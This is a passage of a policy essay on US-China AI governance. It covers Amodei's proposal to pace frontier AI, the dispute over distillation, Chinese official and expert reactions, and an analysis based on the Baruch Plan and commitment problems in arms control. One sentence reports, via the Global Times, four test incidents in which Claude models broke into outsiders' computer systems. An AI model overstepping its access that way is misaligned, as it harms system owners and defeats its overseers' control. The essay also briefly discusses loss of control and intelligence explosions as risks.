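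His requests to Washington on chips, smuggling, foreign data centres and "unauthorized distillation" closely resembled those in Anthropic's May policy paper. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He predicted the measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes this prediction in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

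### How the slowdown depended on the restrictions

In Amodei's plan, the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that China is about six to seven months behind. If Chinese labs keep moving at the same speed, American companies can lose only that much time before China catches up, much less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. He could find the rest by lengthening the lead, through chip controls and action against distillation, or by persuading China to slow down too, which is the purpose of his third step.

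Amodei asked for both, and the first makes the second harder. If Beijing agreed to slow down, it would stop trying to close the gap while Washington was still trying to widen it. As he lists it, the third step includes no promise of chips or a share of the benefits for China in return. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the computing power behind the most advanced models.

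China would gain some protection from American accidents. A botnet that took over the internet would damage Chinese computers too, so Chinese users would be safer if American companies were more careful. But they would be safer whether or not Beijing cooperated, so this benefit gives Beijing little reason to make concessions.

The order of the steps was still more favourable to China than in the 2024 plans. Aschenbrenner wanted to make his offer once the United States was certain to win. Amodei asked American companies to restrain themselves first, and his own company accepted one of the steps without waiting for others. Anthropic's May paper had argued for a longer lead without a rule for using it to improve safety, and the September essay supplied one. But the ceiling meant that American restraint could never put China ahead.

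ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that Amodei may have set the ceiling too low, because Chinese labs would probably slow down too. They gain a lot by learning from the outputs of American models, using efficiency improvements that American labs have already proven, and reading about promising techniques. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not change much. Limits on American computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

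On this view, the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. The analysis also complicates Amodei's plan to stop distillation. An American slowdown holds Chinese labs back only while they follow American ones. If Washington cut them off, they would fall further behind at first but then advance at their own speed, so an American slowdown would slow them less. The effect would be partial, because no crackdown on distillation could stop Chinese researchers from reading published work.

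Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He complains that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also require minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as AI. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as something that could escape human control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient tool of governments when he writes about China. This charge is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes considers both possibilities for China's projects.

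Bauschard is more persuasive about how a growing American lead might look from Beijing. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

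### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. It is uncontroversial for a company to distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run.

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale since at least 2024. According to *美指中企蒸馏AI模型* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. These companies had allegedly used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

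China's Commerce Ministry replied the following evening in a statement that Xinhua published. It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere used, and said it helped developing countries benefit from AI. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying American companies had disclosed in their own research reports that they distilled Chinese models heavily.

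The charge of a double standard is weaker than it sounds, because the American complaint is about access without permission. Chinese labs let anyone download many of their models, and the ministry said that China had opened them to companies worldwide, including American ones. Anthropic had alleged in May that Chinese labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts to gain unauthorized access, and the ministry's statement does not answer that allegation in detail.

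The ministry had a stronger case when it objected to the involvement of security agencies. It argued that Washington was tying the interests of particular companies to national security and using state power to interfere in ordinary business. It also criticised American companies for excluding users in whole regions through their terms of service. A government can have good security reasons to stop distillation, because the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But stopping it also protects American companies from cheaper competitors, and officials in Beijing cannot easily tell which reason matters more to Washington.

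At the end of the statement, the ministry recalled that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and said that China was willing to hold constructive, professional discussions on equal terms. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, mistakenly presented this statement as a response to Amodei's essay. It reported that the Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry said almost exactly this about the US security agencies' announcement on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. KPBS also connects the ministry's remarks to that announcement.

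### The Foreign Ministry and the security minister

The Foreign Ministry commented on the essay in milder terms. When asked about Amodei at a press conference on 14 September, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that AI was important to the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only obstruct global governance, according to Chen Qingrui's Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026).

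In his published remarks, Guo objected to the way Amodei had described China but did not mention chips or distillation. He also did not say whether China thought the main proposal, a slower pace, was a good idea, which committed Beijing to nothing ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published his own essay on social media on 13 September. KPBS reports that he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He cited technology from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that some countries and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure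 at serious risk.

Chen's essay appeared a day after Amodei's, so he may have written it beforehand, and KPBS does not describe it as a reply. It is still evidence of how a senior security official saw the American lead. Amodei feared what China would do if it were ahead, while Chen feared what the United States could already do. Chen worried mainly about foreigners using AI deliberately, but Amodei also worried about systems that nobody controlled. A general slowdown would help with both dangers, but one designed to preserve the American lead would leave Chen's main worry in place.

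### The Global Times and its experts

The harshest reply came from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that is often more aggressive than the Foreign Ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it said the essay looked like a statement about safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times article *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes more of the editorial, which said Amodei's real aims were to curb China's development, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the global system for governing AI.

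The first of these charges is largely accurate, since Amodei said openly that he wanted to slow China's progress. The last is not, because his third step calls for coordination with authoritarian governments, and he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. The newspaper could fairly have said that China would join late. Companies in democracies would agree on the standards and limits in the second step, so Beijing could expect the rules to be written before it joined, although Amodei did not insist on a strict order.

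The editorial also argued that excluding China would "significantly increase" the risk of losing control of AI. The newspaper therefore treated loss of control as a real danger and as a reason to include China.

In a separate report, the Global Times counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and interviewed several experts. Xiang Ligang, an analyst of telecommunications and technology policy, called Amodei's position "inappropriate", "hostile" and "groundless". He said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown needed China's cooperation while demanding restrictions on chips, computing power and models. Amodei could answer that countries often negotiate with rivals while trying to stay ahead of them. But Xiang had identified the plan's weakest point, because Amodei would still have to explain what Beijing would gain from negotiating.

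Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other physical AI at an institute in Shenzhen, once worked with Amodei. He said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. He added that once people believe a technology will settle national security and the future of civilisation, the company that makes it becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. The announcement of 8 September partly supports him, since three security agencies had just acted to protect private companies' models.

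Anthropic also had commercial interests at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that it competes with Chinese open-source models. Commercial motives explain the restrictions on China better than they explain the rest of the essay. A company interested only in profit would have little reason to invite outside evaluators into its offices or ask for limits on its own progress, unless it expected the limits to hurt its competitors more.

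The newspaper's next articles covered the wider American debate. Chen Qingrui's report of 14 September listed recent disclosures by American companies, including four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during tests. Its message was that the winner of an AI race would not escape the dangers. Xin Qiang, the deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, feared that rivalry would leave the major powers without the basic coordination and safeguards they needed. But he said that AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". Xin was objecting to limits that would preserve the present ranking, and his remarks leave room for other kinds.

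Two days later, Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cited experts who saw no important difference between Amodei and the American officials who opposed him. They said both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thought that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", he said. As evidence that the gap is narrowing, Qi cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. This is compatible with a lag of six or seven months, because a newer model can score only slightly higher than an older one on tests where both do well.

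The experts' interpretation is hard to test, because if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, almost any American policy would. They did have some evidence for it, since nearly everyone in the American debate agreed on staying ahead of China. A proposal without that aim might have received a different answer.

None of the Chinese officials and experts quoted in these articles said China should slow down, even if the United States did so first. Ma said the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. The officials and experts did accept that the dangers were shared and that governments should talk about them.

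### Trump's rejection of the slowdown

Amodei ran a company, and the American government did not adopt his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but within two days President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times. KPBS reports that he also called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

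Other officials agreed with him. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs accountable for what they made, but also stressed the importance of staying ahead.

Only the restrictions in Amodei's proposal had the U.S. government's support. Chip controls were already in force and the security agencies had just condemned distillation, but the President had rejected the slowdown. A Chinese official could therefore read the essay as a plan for containment without thinking that Amodei was lying about safety.

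Trump was not doing everything Amodei wanted on the restrictions either. NDTV reports that he was willing to sell China Nvidia's advanced H200 chips, and that his administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation and from taking harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia. One reason was that China could retaliate. It supplies rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and many components for American data centres.

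Beijing had also avoided buying the H200s because it wanted to build up its own chip industry, even though it publicly demands an end to restrictions on technology. Chinese leaders seem to want the freedom to buy American chips without depending on a supplier that could cut them off later. An American offer to relax the chip controls might therefore be worth less to them than their public demands suggest.

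Because Trump rejected the plan, Beijing never had to decide whether to accept it. The replies of September 2026 show how Chinese officials and commentators described the proposal in public, but not what the government would have done if an American president had offered to slow down.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

The two governments kept talking despite the argument over the essay. Xi visited the White House later in September, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement of 26 September used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

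The incident channel resembles what Xiao Qian proposed earlier in the year, though no evidence shows that her proposal led to it. Like the Lima statement of 2024, the channel was easy for Beijing to accept because it applies to both governments from the start and does not limit what anyone may build.

Beijing agreed to it sixteen days after the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over distillation, while the chip controls were still in place. In Geneva in 2024, according to American accounts, Chinese officials refused to discuss safety unless Washington lifted the controls. By September 2026 they no longer insisted on this condition, at least for talks and incident reports.

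In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel, which he called a hotline, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now described his third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", keeping the combination his Chinese critics disliked most. He wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

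Most of the new essay was about American law. Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, which is some evidence against Ma's prediction that the companies only wanted others to change their behaviour. But giving evaluators access does not in itself slow a company down.

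A binding American law would matter more to Beijing than a company's promise, because a company can change its mind and a foreign government cannot check what it does. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal, American restraint would be more credible, but China's objection to the export controls would remain unaddressed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed "globalist regulation". The two sides reportedly reached an understanding about AI in military decisions but did not put it in writing. An unwritten understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, which had a public text that each government could quote to the other. Washington had reportedly tightened its chip restrictions before the meeting. If so, Beijing was still willing to discuss military AI despite the tighter restrictions.

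Chinese discussion of the dangers also continued that month. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, reportedly published an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. An intelligence explosion is the first of the two dangers in Amodei's September essay, and a Party journal is a more authoritative place to discuss it than a technology site. Gao Wen, a senior Chinese computer scientist, reportedly spoke against slowing AI development. Someone can take an intelligence explosion seriously and still oppose a slowdown, if they conclude that China must not let another country reach one first. Aschenbrenner had drawn the same conclusion for the United States in 2024.

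## How far the 1946 case predicts China's reading

Gromyko in 1946 and Amodei's Chinese critics in 2026 both accused the Americans of hiding their real aims. But a government that is behind can have good reason to refuse even an honest rival's offer, because the rival may not keep its word once it has won. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war.

### Why an honest promise can fail

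In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon asks why states go to war. Everyone who fights a war loses lives and money, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) sets out the puzzle with two states dividing a territory worth 1. One state would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. That state can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and its opponent (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they can expect 1 − d, so a peaceful division leaves them d more to share. If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of the value, each state expects 0.4 from fighting and would do better with half the territory.

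Fearon gave three explanations for why states miss such settlements. They may hide their strength or resolve from each other, they may be quarrelling over something they cannot divide, or they may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement. Powell argues that the second problem is a case of the third, because even when states cannot divide what they want, there is some agreement they would both prefer to war if each could rely on the other to keep it.

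This inability is the commitment problem. No higher authority can force a state to keep its word, and a state whose power has grown may want better terms than it agreed to. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in several seemingly different situations. A state may attack a rival before the rival grows too strong, or strike first because surprise would give it a large advantage. States may also fight over something that would strengthen its holder in later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

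Aschenbrenner's offer to China is most like the dispute over the Golan Heights, because China would give up its bargaining power before it could collect any benefits. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem. The rising state wants to promise not to exploit its position, and the declining state wants to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Under a lead-then-share proposal, the United States would be the rising state, although people often describe China that way.

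A state that is losing ground can race to catch up, as the Soviet Union did, instead of going to war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats war and an arms race as equivalent in its model because both are costly ways of preserving a state's power against a rival.

Better communication does not always solve the problem. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and became more willing to fight as it learned what they were. Talks between Washington and Beijing could clear up misunderstandings about AI, but they could also confirm that one government wants something the other will not accept.

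### A worked example

The following example is purely illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any study. A government that is behind must either accept a promise that the leader will share later or race to catch up. It values the possible outcomes as follows:

- The leader keeps its promise to share: 80
- It races and reaches parity: 70
- It stays frozen behind: 20

Racing also costs it 5, whatever the result.

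Suppose the government thinks it has a 60% chance of reaching parity. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 45. If the government thinks the leader will keep its promise with probability t, accepting the offer is worth 80t + 20(1 − t), or 20 + 60t. Accepting is better when 20 + 60t is more than 45, which means t is above 25/60, or about 42%.

If the government is more confident and puts its chance of parity at 90%, racing is worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 − 5 = 60. It should then accept only if t is above 40/60, or about 67%. A government that thought the leader had an even chance of keeping its promise would accept in the first case and refuse in the second, even though it trusted the leader equally in both.

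Suppose that racing also carries a 20% risk of a disaster worth 0 to the government. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 65 − 5 = 47, and the required chance falls to 27/60, or 45%. This would be a strong argument for treating AI as a shared danger if accepting the offer removed the danger, but in a lead-then-share proposal the leader goes on building more powerful AI. If the government faces the same 20% risk after accepting, accepting is worth only 0.8 × (20 + 60t), and t must be above about 65%, so the shared danger makes almost no difference to the decision.

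| Assumptions | Value of racing | Accept if the chance of the promise being kept is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of parity | 45 | 42% |
| 90% chance of parity | 60 | 67% |
| 90% chance of parity; 20% risk of disaster only if it races | 47 | 45% |
| 90% chance of parity; 20% risk of disaster either way | 47 | 65% |

The example also contains an argument for chip export controls. If the controls cut China's chance of parity from 90% to 60%, they lower the trust that a deal requires from 67% to 42%. But they may also make Beijing trust Washington less, and with these numbers they make a deal more likely only if that trust falls by less than 25 percentage points.

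The model leaves out a lot. The government makes a single decision, cannot accept the deal and cheat, and cannot overtake the leader. The leader either keeps its whole promise or breaks all of it. Other countries, domestic politics and prestige play no part. Prestige alone could change the answer. If the government valued having its own technology enough to make parity worth 100, racing with a 90% chance of success would be worth 87, more than the 80 it would get from a promise it was certain the leader would keep. Stalin may have been in roughly this position.

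### Inspections that help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection, the usual remedy for distrust, often fails because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or outmatch. In some disputes, no level of access meets both requirements.

They begin with a deal that has no inspectors, so that one state can detect the other's cheating only with spies, satellites and other intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, such a deal can work only if

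δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. δ measures how much states care about the future. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

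Admitting inspectors raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But the inspectors may also find military weaknesses, recruit informers or identify targets. The inspected state would then do worse in a conflict, and its rival might be tempted to start one. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

Their historical cases include Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements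 likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

The test-ban talks of 1963 followed the same pattern. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that early that year the difference between Washington and Moscow on a comprehensive ban could be summed up as the number of on-site inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

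An inspector at a Soviet uranium mine could have revealed its location to American bombers. Inspecting an AI lab would also risk theft of the technology, because an inspector who knows enough to tell whether the lab is training a forbidden model could learn how it trains its permitted ones, and might be able to copy them. Both governments would fear this theft, and Washington would probably fear it more while American models were better. China would also fear revealing the location and weak points of its data centres. If that exposure cut the value of being left behind from 20 to 10 in the worked example, a government with a 90% chance of parity would need to believe the promise had more than a 71% chance of being kept, up from 67%.

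Civilian uses make inspection harder still. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit costly military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A treaty that limited large AI models would affect hospitals, banks and software companies, whereas a treaty that banned certain warships did little harm to merchant shipping.

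### A gap of months

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI models are only six to seven months behind American ones, although China is much further behind in making the chips that train and run them.

Both can be true because following is easier than leading. A lab that depends on the leader's models and techniques can stay half a year behind for a long time without catching up, so a small gap does not mean parity is close.

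The small gap between American and Chinese models still makes Beijing less likely to accept a promise to share later. Moscow had to wait years for its own bomb, but Beijing can expect its own companies to match today's best American model within months. Washington would have to offer something better than that model, such as future models or a large supply of chips.

All this would change if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A lead of six months could then become the large, rapid shift in power that Powell describes, and China might not have time to catch up. How Beijing reads an offer therefore depends partly on whether its leaders expect this to happen.

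### What else differs from 1946

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the laboratories. Today private companies develop the leading models. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the heads of these companies make decisions that could harm millions of people, although they have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. An American promise to China would have to bind these companies as well as the president, so it would probably need a law. But Gibbons also notes that the companies' business depends on distributing their technology quickly and widely. A promise to sell AI abroad is therefore easier to believe than a promise to give up atomic bombs, provided that Washington lets the companies sell to China.

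Because AI models are software, a company can copy one and send it abroad in hours. This could help a lead-then-share proposal, because if the United States handed over a model at the start, it could not take the model back after winning the race. But the model would soon be out of date, and China would still have to trust Washington to share the next one. Copying also makes limits on AI harder to enforce than limits on uranium, since a stolen or published model can spread to any country with enough computers to run it.

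Verification is also weaker for AI. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Inspectors can count them, but chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Moscow's objection to foreign control and Washington's objection to unverified promises could therefore both return in a stronger form.

The American restrictions already in force may be the main reason China would read Western offers on AI much as the Soviets read the Baruch Plan. In 1946 Washington kept its bomb designs secret and bought up uranium, but Moscow had not been relying on American suppliers for its bomb. China, by contrast, was buying American chips until Washington restricted their sale in 2022. Chinese officials can judge American intentions by how the United States has used its advantage so far.

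Economic ties, by contrast, make American promises somewhat more believable to Beijing. If Washington broke a promise, Beijing could hold back rare earths or components for data centres, which would hurt American manufacturers. Moscow had no comparable economic leverage over the United States in 1946. China's leverage will weaken as both countries reduce their dependence on each other, and it would matter much less if superintelligence gave the United States the overwhelming superiority that Aschenbrenner expects.

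The fear of losing control of AI had no real equivalent in 1946. An atomic bomb could explode by accident but not act on its own. If Chinese leaders believe that AI might escape human control, they have a reason to cooperate that Stalin lacked. But as the worked example shows, this fear favours a deal only if the deal also makes the leading country's AI safer. Amodei's plan met that condition better than Aschenbrenner's because it called for American companies to slow down too.

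No American government has made China an offer of this kind, and that is the hardest difference to allow for. Beijing loses nothing by calling an essay containment. A formal offer would force its leaders to weigh the terms against their chances in a race, and they might then discover disagreements among themselves that public criticism of Amodei never exposed.

### What writers on the nuclear analogy conclude

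*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ greatly. It provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments have considered similar ones before.

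Her review presents the Baruch Plan mainly as a warning. It summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The inference is sensible, but it relies on the Soviets' public explanation, and Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

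Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt that governments will reach a broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see the benefit of restraint. On this view, a large American lead is an obstacle to agreement, whereas supporters of lead-then-share proposals see it as the way to reach one.

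Hatz also reports the lessons that Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the 1940s. They warn that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation. They also find that the shock of the bomb made radical ideas respectable from 1944 to 1951. They caution that the early atomic age is only one case, which is a good reason not to assume that other countries that are behind will answer as Stalin did.

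Hatz searched only for works in English, so she would not have found Su Ruolin and Jia Kai's Chinese article on the same comparison. She also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so her sample was less likely to include writers who found the comparison useless. She does discuss several critics. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, for example, argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs so much from nuclear technology that policy based on the comparison is conceptually flawed.

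In September 2026 two experts criticised the comparison in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. Minval Politika's Russian translation gives much of their argument. They say governments can track nuclear materials far better than AI components, private companies are developing AI faster than states can regulate it, and AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Gibbons quotes their point that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

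They also think people exaggerate how well the nuclear order worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. But India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb, and did. This record weakens the argument for offering China a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries that accepted such bargains mostly depended on the United States or already had doubts about the bomb, and neither is true of China and AI.

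Gibbons is less interested in treaties than in control at home. Governments guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies release their models widely, and she cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that even testing is insecure. She argues that if the most advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons. LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly maintained in a podcast the following month, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. American rules would also help with China, because a government that cannot control its own companies cannot credibly promise how they will behave.

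### Terms that might change China's answer

Commitment problems are worst when power shifts suddenly, so a deal is more credible if both sides make small concessions at the same time. If one side stops, the other has lost only one small concession. China has already accepted small measures that apply equally to it and the United States, including the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes as only a starting point. Limits on frontier AI would be harder to divide into equal steps. Closing a tenth of each country's data centres would preserve the United States' relative lead, while the same cap on both countries would require much larger American cuts.

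**Early benefits.** China would lose less from a broken promise if it received something valuable first. Suppose early benefits raise the value of being left behind from 20 to 40 in the worked example. A government with a 90% chance of parity would then accept if it thought the promise was more than 50% likely to be kept, down from 67%. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests, more speculatively, that developing frontier AI together or sharing access to it could persuade countries to join a system of rules. It also warns that AI's military uses could make it hard to distribute widely.

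The kind of benefit also matters. Washington could safely offer access to American models over the internet because it could cut off that access if China cheated, but for the same reason the offer would do little to reassure Beijing. Chips and copies of models would reassure Beijing more because China could keep them, but the United States could not recover them.

**Joint verification.** Most proposals for inspecting AI aim to catch cheating by the country that is behind. They don't address China's main worry, which is whether the United States will keep its word. For that, Chinese inspectors would need to check American labs too, or both governments would need to accept the findings of an independent body. Hatz describes work by Baker, who thinks verification could become manageable if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Counting chips would reveal less about how a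 lab trains its models than reading its code would, so it might come closer to meeting Coe and Vaynman's two requirements. But it would miss some violations, such as training a model much more efficiently on permitted hardware.

Relief from chip controls would meet China's most frequent public demand and provide early evidence of good faith. If Washington lifted the controls before reaching a deal, China would have a better chance in a race and might need more persuading to stop. Lifting them in stages as China accepted limits would reward compliance at each step. Beijing's reluctance to buy H200 chips suggests a limit to how much it would value this relief.

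Critics can object that each of these concessions reduces the American lead. Chips help Chinese labs train better models, shared models help them learn new methods, and inspections expose American techniques. A government that sees its lead as protection against dictatorship or dangerous AI will want a lot in return for giving up any of it.

The objection is strongest if China would take the concessions and keep racing. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia do not want stability as the United States understands it, and that their opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible. His argument concerns arms control in general, and China's nuclear record only partly supports it, because Beijing stopped testing and signed the comprehensive test ban while still far behind in test data. But if he is right about AI, better terms would strengthen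 China without restraining it.

A country has less reason to hold on to a lead that will shrink anyway. The American atomic monopoly ended three years after Baruch's speech, and the United States got nothing in exchange. If Chinese labs will soon catch up in AI, the United States could do better by trading part of its lead while it still has one. Anthropic would dispute that they will soon catch up, since it expects tighter controls to widen the gap.

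Two governments that wanted an agreement could still delay it by holding out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that the shared benefits of cooperation compete with each side's wish for the best possible deal. The United States has a reason to wait if it expects its lead in AI to grow, as does China if it expects to catch up.

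Waiting until the United States and China are level in AI would remove much of the commitment problem, because a country that broke its promises would face an equal rival. But the period before that could be the most dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear the same about AI. A smaller American lead could therefore make an agreement with China easier to reach, but it could also make an accident more likely before the two countries sign one.
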